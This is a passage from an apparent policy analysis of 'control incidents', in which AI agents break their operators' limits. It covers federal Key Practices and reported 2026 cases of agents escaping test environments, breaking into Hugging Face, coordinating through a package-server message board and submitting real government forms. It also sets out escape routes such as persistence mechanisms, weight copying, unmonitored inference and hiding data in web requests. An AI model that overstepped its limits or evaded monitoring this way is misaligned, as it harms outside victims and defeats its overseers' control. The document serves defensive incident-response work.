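The wording of the federal definition doesn't require an attacker, but an attacker is responsible in all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give. In a separate presentation at the workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) listed the roles that AI might play in an incident. AI might be the victim, which fits the playbook's definition. It might also help an attacker or a defender by deceiving people or multiplying the force of an operation. The list has no obvious place for an agent that attacks a company on nobody's behalf.

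Raunak and Cihon came closer to the October definition. They proposed one category for attacks on AI and another for "AI-induced incidents", which required harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. The second category included criminals using a model to help make a biological weapon, chatbots encouraging a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. NIST's invitation to the event had already described AI systems as both targets and sources of risk, according to PACC-CCAP's *NIST Workshop on AI Incident Management*.

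Only some of the incidents in that second category are control incidents. The October definition excludes criminal misuse, because the person misusing the agent has directed it, and a model's factual errors, unless they lead an agent to break a limit. It also covers some incidents outside the category, because it does not require harm. An agent that disables its own monitoring for an hour and does nothing else has caused a control incident if the action was significant, even if nobody was harmed.

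Other definitions of AI incidents depend on harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses an "effects-based" definition, which begins with events that resulted in real-world harm. Workshop slides published by NIST likewise describe ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard for reporting AI incidents, as covering harm-related incidents. Such definitions suit a public register, because outsiders can often see harm but not a company's internal limits. For an operator they apply rather late, because its limits have already failed by the time there is harm to record.

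The term "control incident" also sounds like "loss of control", which is usually much worse. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for situations where human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic cases into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. A control incident can end within a minute, when somebody stops the agent. All the incidents of summer 2026 were of this less severe kind, although the one at OpenAI lasted much longer.

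### Applying the definition to cases

The definition gives clear answers in some situations and leaves others open.

**An agent leaves its test environment to look for the answers.** This is a control incident, even though the agent was pursuing the goal it was given. The operator told the agent to solve the problems and isolated it so that it would solve them inside the test environment. By breaking out, the agent compromises a technical control that defines the task. A company would have a weak argument that the action wasn't significant, even if the agent only read a public web page while outside. The isolation protects everybody outside, and an agent that can get through it to read a page can also do something worse.

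**An agent that is supposed to attack a practice target attacks a real one.** This is also a control incident, because the order to hack covers only the practice target. One of Anthropic's cases was less simple, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. That case still counts, even though the agent arguably did as the instructions asked, because they described a fictional target and an environment without internet access. The agent could have inferred from this that real companies were out of bounds. It would not be a control incident if an evaluator had mistakenly typed a real company's network address into the instructions and the agent had attacked it. The operator would then have directed the attack, however unintentionally, and the evaluator would be at fault.

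**An attacker hijacks an agent.** If the agent follows the attacker's hidden instruction to steal data, the agencies count the theft as instructed, so it is a cybersecurity incident in which the attacker used the agent as a tool. Only actions that go beyond the attacker's instructions could amount to a control incident.

**An operator gives a vague order and the agent deletes valuable data.** Suppose an employee tells an agent to clear out old files and it deletes the company's customer records. If the records were in the folder it was supposed to clear and it misjudged which ones were old, the agent did its job badly without compromising a limit. If it found an administrator's password elsewhere and used it to delete protected files, it caused a control incident. If it had permission to delete the records but should have realised that nobody wanted it to, the classification depends entirely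 on whether the company can reasonably claim an implicit limit. A large loss makes the deletion significant but does not show that there was a limit.

**An agent tries to break a limit and fails.** If a blocked connection stops the agent, the event is normally a near-miss, as when OpenAI's agent tried and failed to reach the internet on May 8. If the agent gets past one barrier and a second stops it, it has already compromised a control, and the event is an incident if that action was significant. The word "policies" complicates this, because an agent with a written instruction not to use the internet violates it by trying, even if the connection is blocked, and it is unclear whether that "compromises" the policy. Most companies would probably record a single blocked attempt as a near-miss, but an agent that tried several hundred different ways out deserves more attention.

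**One agent directs another.** In a multi-agent system, a coordinating agent often divides up the work and gives orders to sub-agents. The coordinating agent is neither the operator nor, normally, an adversary. If it passes on a task that the operator set, the sub-agent is acting on the operator's instructions. If it invents an order to break into another company, the sub-agent's action is uninstructed, even though it obeyed an order, because nobody outside the system directed the break-in. One of OpenAI's agents waited to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO". The second agent had no authority to give permission, so the attack was still uninstructed. But if an attacker had hijacked the coordinating agent, the orders would have come from the attacker, and the exclusion for adversaries would apply.

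**An ordinary user gives the instruction.** This is the largest gap in the definition. Many companies let customers or employees give tasks to an agent, and these people are often neither the operator nor an adversary. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $100, and a customer politely asks for $5,000 and gets it. The shop arguably directed any refund within the limit through its general instruction to help customers. But neither the shop nor an adversary directed the $5,000 refund, so on a literal reading it is uninstructed, even though the agent did what the customer asked. If the sum counts as significant, the refund is a control incident.

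The answer could be different if the customer counts as an adversary. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, suggests a rule of this kind for misuse, under which any request that a hosted model is not supposed to serve is a security incident. McGregor directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs a public database of AI incidents. The rule works well for someone who knowingly tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, but badly for the polite customer, who may not know there is a limit. The same problem arises when an agent follows bad advice in an honest but outdated software manual, since the manual's author is no more an adversary than the customer is.

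### The NSA's shorter description

In its October 20 press release, the NSA described control incidents as significant actions by agents "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This wording is easier to follow than the formal definition, but it gives different results in several of these cases.

The customer who asked for $5,000 got what they intended, so there was no incident under the NSA's description. The hijacked agent would count, because its user did not intend it to steal anything and the description does not exclude incidents caused by attackers. An agent that books a flight to the wrong city would also count if the mistake is significant, even though it broke no limit. An agent that switches off its monitoring inside a sealed test environment might not count, because "real-world impacts" suggests an effect beyond the test.

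The press release's examples are also narrower than those in the footnote. All three are cybersecurity problems: unsanctioned network activity, the movement of sensitive data to unauthorised systems, and the use of vulnerabilities to gain access. Someone who read only the press release would not learn that a control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment or a moving machine. Organisations writing their own criteria under item 2.1 would do better to start from the formal definition and add a rule for ordinary users.

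## Whether incidents without an attacker need a category of their own

In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter argues that companies can no longer safely assume a person is behind an intrusion, because their own agents now commonly cause unintended events that security staff have to manage. If an incident has no hacker, a response plan that starts by looking for one could waste the most important hours.

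A new category for incidents without an attacker is worth having only if they are common or serious enough to plan for and existing plans handle them badly.

### How many AI incidents involve an attacker

The best-known count comes from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies. In 2021 it worked with the law firm BNH.AI to analyse 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021. According to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), 95% of them involved no attacker.

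Failures without an attacker are therefore nothing new in AI, but the count is weak evidence about agents because it ends before companies began running agents of the present kind. In-Q-Tel's examples of unintentional failures include discrimination, user error and data drift, in which the data a system processes in use gradually diverge from its training data. Only one of its examples, "unauthorized decisions", sounds much like a control incident, and Brennen gives no separate number for it. The reliance on media reports probably also raises the percentage, because journalists can find people whom a biased system has treated unfairly, whereas a company that has had a model stolen may never tell anyone.

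In-Q-Tel did not create a separate category for failures without an attacker. Its definition of an AI incident covers any undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system that causes actual or potential harm, whether or not somebody intended it. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The plan works equally well if the cause turns out to be an attacker, which is a point in favour of a single category.

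NIST was still focused on attackers in May 2026, when Nelson presented possible updates to SP 800-61. In Nelson's examples, an attacker could use AI to write more convincing fraudulent emails, and a defender could use it to run a honeypot, a decoy system that lures intruders. Even an AI that carried out a whole hacking campaign by itself did so for an attacker. Nelson also asked which example incidents would justify new guidance, and OpenAI's agents caused such an incident two months later. By November, NIST was describing the workshop's subject more broadly, as attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

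### What responders lose without an attacker

Some security specialists doubt that much has changed. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), Ben Bernstein, who manages a team of advisers at the security company Huntress, says an intrusion by an agent would not "play out all that differently" from one by a person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found exposed systems, stole credentials, gained higher privileges and moved from one connected system to the next, as human intruders do. Nextgov says the difference is speed and scale.

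The victim can largely respond as it would to any other intrusion. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access without knowing whose they were, and it would have done the same to a criminal gang. But for the organisation running the agent, the intruder is its own software, working on a task that the organisation assigned. Several things that responders normally learn from an attacker, or do to one, are not useful in that case.

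One difference is motive. Responders guess what an intruder wants so that they know where to look next. A gang after a ransom will probably try to destroy the backups, while a spy will copy documents and try to stay unnoticed. An agent's assigned task is a less reliable guide to what it will do next. OpenAI knew that its agents were solving hacking exercises, but few people would have predicted from this that they would break into another company to learn how a scorer checked for cheating. Operators have the advantage that they can often read the agent's reasoning, but they have to read it in time and treat it with suspicion, as Anthropic learned.

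Security software also commonly looks for signs of stolen credentials, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. An agent inside a company uses an account that the company gave it and may have permission for every action it takes, so a monitor that checks only identity will find nothing wrong. Identity checks can still catch some agents, because those that go beyond what their own accounts allow often need someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

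Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, also serves a different purpose when an AI agent was responsible. Identifying a human attacker lets police pursue a suspect and other companies watch for the tools and network addresses that the same group has used before. Police can't arrest an agent, and an agent that improvises may use entirely different methods next time. An operator with good records can identify its own agents quickly, although OpenAI took until a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended to do so. The operator then has to work out why the agents did it. The cause may be the model's training, the wording of the task or a fault in the test environment, so investigators need AI researchers as well as security staff.

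The usual method fails most clearly at eviction, when responders remove the intruder, close the way in and restore the damaged systems. An operator can stop its own agent, but the next copy of the same model, given the same task, may do the same thing by another route. OpenAI's repairs in early July kept its agents off the internet for only a day after testing resumed. The repairs had blocked one method but left the agents just as likely to look for others. The seventh of the Key Practices, on verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work, addresses this problem.

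Not all of these difficulties come from the absence of an attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that ordinary incident response assumes that systems behave predictably, that engineers can patch their flaws and that evidence lies in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. Often none of these assumptions holds for AI systems. But the alliance's example is a company that discovers an attacker has been exploiting its AI assistant through prompt injection for three weeks. That company also has to stop an unpredictable agent and reconstruct what it did, yet the Key Practices exclude actions that an attacker directed. In the first hours of a response, the operator mainly needs to know whether an agent is doing the damage. Whether an attacker directed the agent becomes more important later, when the operator has to choose between blocking an outsider and correcting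 its own agent.

### The precedent of industrial control systems

Engineers have had a similar argument about industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power stations, pipelines and waterworks. In *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?*, a blog post written with the engineer Joe Weiss, Eilts and Lynn (2026) argue that many organisations wrongly leave accidents out of their counts of cyber incidents. They define a cyber incident as electronic communication that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, whether or not it is malicious. Many people in the field take the term to mean a data breach.

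Their clearest figures come from the US electricity industry. In 2018, the Department of Energy added a reporting category for control centres that completely lose the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid for at least 30 minutes. More than 200 such events have occurred since then, and the department classed fewer than five as cyber-related.

An organisation starts its cyber response plan only after somebody identifies an incident as cyber-related, so an event with another label may never receive a full investigation of its cause, and cyber insurance may not cover it. Misclassification can also hide attacks. For more than a year, Iran treated the damage from Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged its nuclear centrifuges, as equipment trouble.

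Some of the post's other evidence is less convincing. Weiss counts nearly 20 million control system incidents and more than 30,000 deaths, but his database is not public, so nobody else can check the totals. The post also defines cyber incidents very broadly, including the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in which faulty sensor data fed a flawed flight control system. Accident investigators may reasonably ask what they would gain by calling such a crash a cyber incident. The electricity figures don't depend on the database, but they show only how the department classified the events. A power company might have handled many of them well under another name.

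Still, having a broad definition did not make people in the control industry apply it broadly. That precedent answers the most obvious objection to a new category, which is that the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers events without an attacker. Eilts, the chief information officer of New Orleans' water and sewerage board, blames a division between operators and security staff. Operators can tell when a plant is behaving oddly but aren't trained to recognise a cyber cause, while security staff have that training but don't know what normal operation looks like.

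OpenAI had a similar division between the internal team that noticed some of the agents' activity in May and the people who later led the security response. A researcher who sees an agent get around a restriction may think of it as a problem with the experiment. If the company has defined that behaviour as a control incident, the researcher has a reason to call the security team.

A separate name could also cause the opposite mistake, where a company records a break-in by its agent as a control incident and never starts its cyber response plan. NIST, NSA and CISA reduce this risk by letting an event carry both labels. Eilts, Lynn and Weiss report that organisations hesitate to call an event cyber-related because the label can trigger reporting duties and harm their reputation. The Key Practices attach no compulsory duty to the term "control incident", which makes it easier for companies to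 use honestly. A law that attached such a duty could make companies reluctant to use this term too.

### Competing explanations and their remedies

The definition does not specify why an agent broke its limits. People disagree about what caused the summer's incidents, and therefore about what to fix. The Key Practices suit some of the proposed fixes much better than others.

One explanation is a failure of alignment, meaning that the model's aims differ from those its developers intended. Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Washington think tank CNAS published *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), which stressed that no human had directed the intrusion. CNAS concluded that advanced AI can take consequential, harmful actions against its operator's intent, and that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it reliably.

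The agents' written reasoning supports part of this view. Many of OpenAI's agents knowingly exceeded their limits, and in Anthropic's replays Mythos 5 kept attacking despite growing signs that its targets were real. A secure test environment would have prevented the damage without changing either tendency. But both tendencies appeared in hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, and may be weaker in ordinary use.

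If alignment is the problem, the remedy is to change how developers train models and, until that works, to slow down or hold back the riskiest ones. The Key Practices include little of this. None of the ten titles mentions correcting a model's aims, and the items under the first practice concern the model's surroundings, such as its access, network connections and instructions. An organisation could follow all of those items and still be using a model that would attack outsiders whenever it got the chance.

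Others see a failure of ordinary security. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the incidents to faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that talk of AI "going rogue" is self-serving hype that leads regulators to the wrong fixes. Companies have an interest in such talk because it makes their products sound powerful and makes them sound less careless. The experts consulted for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) likewise think that AI models can be tested for such risks and that familiar security and policy measures can largely control the risks.

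This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents well, because a configuration error had left the internet connection open. It fits OpenAI's less completely, because the agents there got out through previously unknown flaws in a package server, and a company can't patch flaws it doesn't know about. But it is established security practice to expect some barriers to fail, and to use several of them along with monitoring. OpenAI was not monitoring that evaluation the way it monitored much of its other work.

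The Key Practices cover most of the technical part of this remedy by recommending least privilege, a strict list of permitted network connections and a monitored gateway. Thallam also suggests that Congress could set up a system for reporting incidents. Practice 9 calls for companies to notify the government voluntarily, but those with the most to hide are the least likely to do so.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two. They treat AI as a powerful but normal technology, whose risks people should identify and deal with one by one. They see the incidents mainly as a security problem, and argue that OpenAI did not protect its systems adequately and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. However, they reject the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old security techniques.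 They consider keeping agents within limits, which they call AI control, an unsolved problem that will become harder as agents improve.

Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect an extra dollar to do more good in control than in alignment. They want research into better methods, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes within companies so that staff adopt those tools. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which would give companies a financial reason to take precautions that they neglected last summer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

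Their case for control depends on detecting misbehaviour, and they take some comfort in how badly current agents hide their traces. Many people in AI safety expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If they do, monitors that read an agent's reasoning will become less useful, and control will depend more on the agent's honesty, which is a matter of alignment. Anthropic's new monitors already had a version of this problem when they took Mythos 5's reasoning about the PyPI attack at face value. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies locked their systems down quickly after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do.

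The Key Practices are closest to Kapoor and Narayanan's position. They start from established security measures, add others specific to agents, and devote one practice to organisational readiness and two to monitoring. They omit only the part about liability, which the three agencies cannot create in a voluntary document.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, instead compares the summer's events with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many more computers than its author had apparently intended. That accident led to the creation of CERT, the first national team for responding to computer emergencies. The "normal accident" of the title is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex, closely connected systems will sooner or later produce even without gross negligence.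 The foundation cites a study by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who found that the main difficulty for incident response between 1989 and 2005 was trust rather than technique. On this view, companies need people they are willing to call when something goes wrong. Item 2.3, on channels for outsiders to report incidents to a company, and the three practices in the Report stage are places to start, but companies will use them only if they trust whoever receives the information.

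### Damage without malice

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) raises a similar concern, based on a more general argument about goals. He distinguishes people who use AI to hack from AI that hacks without anyone asking it to, and considers the second more dangerous because it may go unnoticed.

His explanation is that people never specify a goal completely. Someone who asks a colleague for coffee doesn't need to tell them not to snatch a cup from a stranger. People infer such limits from context, but an AI system may not. In one of his examples, a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back to register a collision. The robot met the goal as the researcher had expressed it but defeated its purpose, without any malice.

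This supports the agencies' decision to leave motive out of the definition of a control incident and include implicit limits. But a lack of context does not fully explain the summer's incidents, since many of OpenAI's agents understood at least in part that they were breaking a limit. Better instructions would probably help more with an agent that misunderstands a limit than with one that recognises it and breaks it anyway.

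Schneier's hardest case for the Key Practices involves no break-in. In 2015, investigators caught Volkswagen using software that its engineers had deliberately written to detect emissions tests and make its cars run differently during them. Schneier suggests that an AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test might invent the same trick, and that its programmers would be satisfied with the result. If the company had an implicit rule against cheating regulators, the AI's trick would fit the definition of a control incident. But the agent would only have written engine software, as its operator asked. A monitor looking for unexpected activity might find nothing to report, and somebody would have to test the car on the road to discover the trick.

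## Preparation before an incident (practices 1 and 2)

The Prepare stage covers what an organisation does before it starts an agent. Practice 1 deals with technical controls and practice 2 with people and procedures. NIST, NSA and CISA base both practices on established security measures, but say that agents raise new problems because they act on their own and may behave differently each time they attempt the same task.

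Much of this would be familiar to anyone who protects a company network. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026), published a month before the Key Practices, is meant to help organisations defend themselves against intruders, including those who use AI. Its principles include least privilege, several layers of defence, and planning as though an intruder had already got in. Restricting access and network connections (items 1.1 and 1.5), planning responses (1.6), building an emergency stop (1.7) and following good engineering practice (1.10) are ordinary security measures applied to AI systems. The drills, reporting channels and outside audits in practice 2 are also well established in security.

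The newer items cover things that don't apply to a company's ordinary programs. A payroll system, for example, doesn't need written rules of conduct (1.3), leave messages for other programs (1.2) or look for a computer where it can run unobserved (1.4). Using AI to attack the controls (1.9) is also fairly new. Item 1.8 extends an old assumption, that an intruder has already got in, to the organisation's own agents.

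### Access and network connections

Least privilege limits what an agent can damage with its own permissions. An agent that only summarises reports doesn't need to be able to delete them. Finding out in advance what each task requires takes longer than giving the agent the same access as the employee who uses it. Permissions that are too narrow also cause problems, because an agent that lacks a file it needs may go looking for it, as an OpenAI agent did in May. Before a run starts, somebody should check that the agent can finish the task with the access it has.

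An organisation can't restrict access that it doesn't know about. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warned NIST's May workshop that AI systems create accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders use. Saul runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security incidents. He recommends keeping an up-to-date list of credentials that records, for each one, its permissions, its normal behaviour, the person responsible for it and a tested way to revoke it.

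Item 1.5 recommends limiting network access with a strict allowlist where possible. An allowlist lets an agent contact only the listed addresses, so it also blocks connections that nobody thought to forbid. Any traffic the agent needs should go through a monitored gateway, a single point where the operator can record it and cut it off.

An allowlist prevents failures like one that Anthropic disclosed in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. If the allowlist had contained only the practice form's address, the model could not have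 reached the real one.

Some tasks need the open web, however, and any service on an allowlist could give an agent a way out, as OpenAI's package server did. An agent can use a website that accepts posts to send messages or stolen data, even if the operator allowed the site only for downloads. The gateway can reduce this risk by letting the agent read from a site but not write to it, although the agent could still hide a little data in the web addresses it requests.

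### What agents leave behind

Item 1.2 recommends single-use infrastructure, in which the operator builds a new environment for each run and destroys it afterwards, so that files, passwords and notes from one run are not available to the next. It also recommends limiting communication between agents to intended channels. For example, if a coordinating agent has to give orders to sub-agents, the operator can provide one channel that records every message.

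Any shared service that agents can write to, even a calendar or a list of bug reports, could become a message board like the one on OpenAI's package server. The operator can make such services read-only or give each agent its own copy. Both options take extra computing and staff time, which adds up when thousands of agents are running. The operator also has to copy an environment's logs elsewhere before destroying it, or the evidence will be lost.

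Fresh environments don't remove what an agent has left outside them, such as the accounts that later agents reused in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Item 1.4 covers more of this problem by recommending that organisations identify, map and restrict potential "persistence mechanisms" inside and outside their own systems. Persistence mechanisms are ways for a program to keep running or come back after someone has stopped it. An agent might schedule a task for the following night, create a second user account or put a copy of its instructions on another machine.

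The agencies give special attention to two channels, copying model weights and unmonitored inference (running a trained model to get output from it). An agent that copied its model's weights to an outside computer could keep running after every machine the operator knew about had been shut down. An agent with a stolen key to a company's model service could start more copies of a model where no monitor reads their output, without stealing any weights.

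Either would weaken most of the other controls, because the operator can restrict and stop only the agents it can find. The first is somewhat easier to prevent with large models, because their weights take up so much storage that a cap on outgoing data would slow the copying. Preventing the second requires the operator to know every place where its models can run and who holds the keys, which is difficult at a company whose researchers constantly start new experiments.

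### Written limits

Under item 1.3, operators should give agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and any "bounds, restrictions, or rules of engagement". The term "rules of engagement" is also used in penetration testing, where a company hires people to break into its systems and agrees with them beforehand on what they may attack.

Of the controls in practice 1, written instructions take the least effort to put in place. They should state what the agent may not do and what it should do when it gets stuck. In the visa case, one sentence telling the model to stop and report if the practice form failed to load might have prevented the incident.

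However, instructions don't physically prevent anything, and they can also spoil a test. Evaluators testing whether a model respects unstated limits can't include those limits in the instructions, so the network and access controls have to provide all the protection.

### Automatic responses and emergency stops

The control policy recommended in item 1.6 sets out what the organisation will do in defined scenarios and includes the means to enforce those responses automatically. For example, under such a policy, software could suspend any agent that tries to switch off its own logging, without waiting for a person to decide.

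Deciding in advance helps with speed and judgement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only hours to gain wide control of its servers. If a policy at OpenAI had listed unauthorised messages between agents as a reason to stop, the on-call staff who let the run continue in June would not have had to decide mid-shift how much the messages mattered.

Stopping a large training run over a false alarm wastes expensive computing time, so a company has a reason to set its thresholds high. A list of scenarios also covers only what somebody has thought of, and nobody at OpenAI had planned for a message board. A general rule to pause an agent whenever it does something staff can't explain would cover more cases but cause more interruptions.

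Item 1.7 covers ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent. Blocking might cut one connection, containing would confine the agent to a small part of the system, and terminating would end the run. These mechanisms need to be outside the agent's reach. OpenAI's agents had administrator rights on the package server, so they could have interfered with any stop command that depended on that server.

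Stopping an agent can do damage, especially when a business depends on it. Saul says customers often improvise and find that ending an agent halfway through a job corrupts data that other systems use, or that isolating a database takes a whole service offline. Sometimes this does more harm than the attacker did. He recommends a decision tree for each component that sets out what the component does for the business, the ways to contain it, the disruption each would cause and who has the authority to accept that disruption. A company that only tests agents in an isolated environment has less to lose by stopping them, so it can act on weaker evidence.

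### Expecting agents to find weaknesses

Item 1.8 recommends that organisations build their security controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, and a vulnerability is a flaw in the software itself.

The word "frequently" matters because security teams face more flaws than they can repair, so they normally rank them by how likely an attacker is to find and use each one and how much damage that would do. A flaw in an obscure internal server usually ranks low because an outsider would have to get through several other defences to reach it. But an agent under test is already inside those defences, and it may be good at hacking and have many hours to look around.

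Running many agents makes this worse. Suppose each run has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. With 5,000 runs, it is more than 99%. With enough runs, the operator should therefore expect some agent to find a flaw that any single agent would almost certainly miss. If agents can exchange messages, the one that finds the flaw can share it with the rest.

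It is harder to say how often agents find such flaws. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) discusses an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour in late September. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. But not every unexpected action exploits a flaw, and we can't calculate a rate from the number of episodes without knowing the number of runs. OpenAI's agents quickly found a new way out after the repairs in early July, which is better evidence for the agencies' assumption.

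These flaws are common. The NSA's guide says that in its testing and defence work, the agency keeps finding unchanged default settings, networks without enough internal divisions and inadequate monitoring. An organisation that takes item 1.8 seriously would repair internal test systems as urgently as internet-facing ones, and check the settings before every run. It would also keep customer data and model weights off any network that an agent could reach by breaking through a single barrier.

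This item probably takes the most work in practice 1, because it removes the usual reason for leaving low-priority flaws unfixed. It also makes item 1.10, on good engineering practice, more important, since ordinary work such as protecting stored data and writing software securely reduces the number of flaws that agents can find.

### Testing the controls with people and AI

Under item 1.9, organisations should have both people and AI systems red-team their controls (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses) before using them. They should use AI for this only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems". This limit is about who attacks the controls during a test, although Johnson reads it as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain models.

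AI is useful for red-teaming because it can try far more approaches than a human team and resembles the agents the controls will have to contain. However, an AI red-teamer is a capable agent instructed to break through barriers, as were the agents behind the summer's worst incidents. If the controls fail, there may be nothing else to stop it from reaching the systems behind them. A human tester who gets through can recognise that they have reached a hospital's or power company's network and stop.

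The agencies require that harm "could not" result, so a low probability of harm would not meet their condition. The obvious way to comply is to copy the controls into a separate environment with nothing critical connected to it. But the copy may lack an incorrect setting or forgotten connection that makes the real system unsafe, so people would still have to test the original.

A company that runs critical systems takes the risk that item 1.9 is meant to avoid if it tests its defences with AI, but if it never does, a hostile AI may be the first to find the gaps. NIST, NSA and CISA list AI red-teaming for critical systems as an area for future work. Until they publish more guidance, the cautious course is to use AI only to test copies of the systems and have people test the live ones.

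### An example: an agent that fixes bugs

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its billing program. The code is in one repository, which stores the program's files and records every change to them. The company could set up the agent as follows.

| Control | Setting | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read the repository and the list of bugs. Write only to a separate branch, a working copy of the code. No access to other repositories or customer data. The key expires after eight hours. | 1.1 |
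| Machine | A new virtual machine for each run. The company saves the logs elsewhere and then deletes the machine. | 1.2 |
| Allowlist | The repository and a read-only library of approved software packages, both through a gateway that records every request. | 1.5 |
| Written scope | "Fix the listed bugs in this repository only. Do not use any credentials you find, contact anyone or change the logging. If you cannot fix a bug within these limits, leave it and explain why." | 1.3 |

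The company also decides in advance when software will step in, as items 1.6 and 1.7 recommend.

| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| One request to an address that isn't on the allowlist | Block and record it |
| Five such requests within ten minutes | Pause the agent and call an engineer |
| Use of a credential that the company didn't issue to the agent | End the run and revoke its key |
| An attempt to change the logs or reach another machine | End the run, revoke its key and call the security team |

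Now suppose one bug requires a package that the approved library doesn't have. The agent tries a public download site, and the gateway blocks the request. It should then leave the bug unfixed and explain why. Instead it finds an old administrator password in the repository and uses it to log in to the library and add the package. The login triggers the third rule, and the run ends within seconds.

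The agent's actions count as a control incident because it broke an explicit limit and got into a system with rights it wasn't supposed to have. The company also learned that permissions were wider than they looked, because anyone who could read the repository could find the password. It should remove the password from the repository, change it and search for others. It should also add the missing package, or the next agent will have the same reason to look for a way around the restriction.

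One risk remains even if every control works. The agent is writing code for a billing program, and the finished program will run on other machines with access to customers' accounts. Harmful code in the agent's branch could take actions on those machines that the agent couldn't take itself. The company therefore needs a person to review each change before it becomes part of the program. This review will probably take more staff time than all the other controls in the example.

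### Drills, reports from outsiders and audits

The controls in the example help only if the engineer answers the call and knows what to do, which practice 2 addresses. Item 2.2 recommends drills that cover detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting control incidents. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026), an opinion article for government agencies, argues that checklists and plans aren't enough, and that only realistic, military-style exercises will expose blind spots before a real attack does.

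The easiest kind of drill to run is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident. Brennen describes one that In-Q-Tel uses, in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to assess a video with grave international consequences. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to withdraw the tool, but the organisation can only test its emergency stop by stopping some running agents and accepting the interruption.

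The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, publishes a self-assessment with questions that would make good exercises. One question is whether an organisation could switch to AI capacity under its own control if its model provider refused to analyse the evidence during an incident. Hugging Face had to make that switch in July. Another is whether the organisation has practised handling two or more serious incidents in the same week. Drills for control incidents should include AI researchers as well as security staff.

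Item 2.3 recommends a channel through which outsiders can report control incidents. Software companies have long had similar channels for reporting flaws in their products, but people may use this one while an agent is attacking their systems, so somebody has to read the messages at night and at weekends. Staff will also have to filter out false reports, because victims of ordinary hackers may blame an AI company.

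A reporting channel helps only if the victim knows whose agent attacked it. Hugging Face did not know in July, so it couldn't have reported the attack to OpenAI through any channel. An operator could have its gateway add a contact address to everything its agents send, but traffic from agents that escape by another route won't carry the address. Potential victims can prepare too. One of the SANS questions is whether an organisation's response plan covers a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to ask for and what the organisation owes its own customers.

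Item 2.4 recommends working with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson describes their role as assessing a company's controls and its monitoring of agent tests. He also reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms instead.

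Establishing why agents attacked Hugging Face required researchers who could interpret thousands of pages of model reasoning, but a conventional security firm would probably be better at finding an open connection or a flaw in a package server. Many of the summer's incidents involved such weaknesses, so the critics have a good case for adding security firms, but a weaker one for replacing the researchers. Either kind of auditor would need access to unreleased models and internal networks, which creates further security risks.

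### Severity scores

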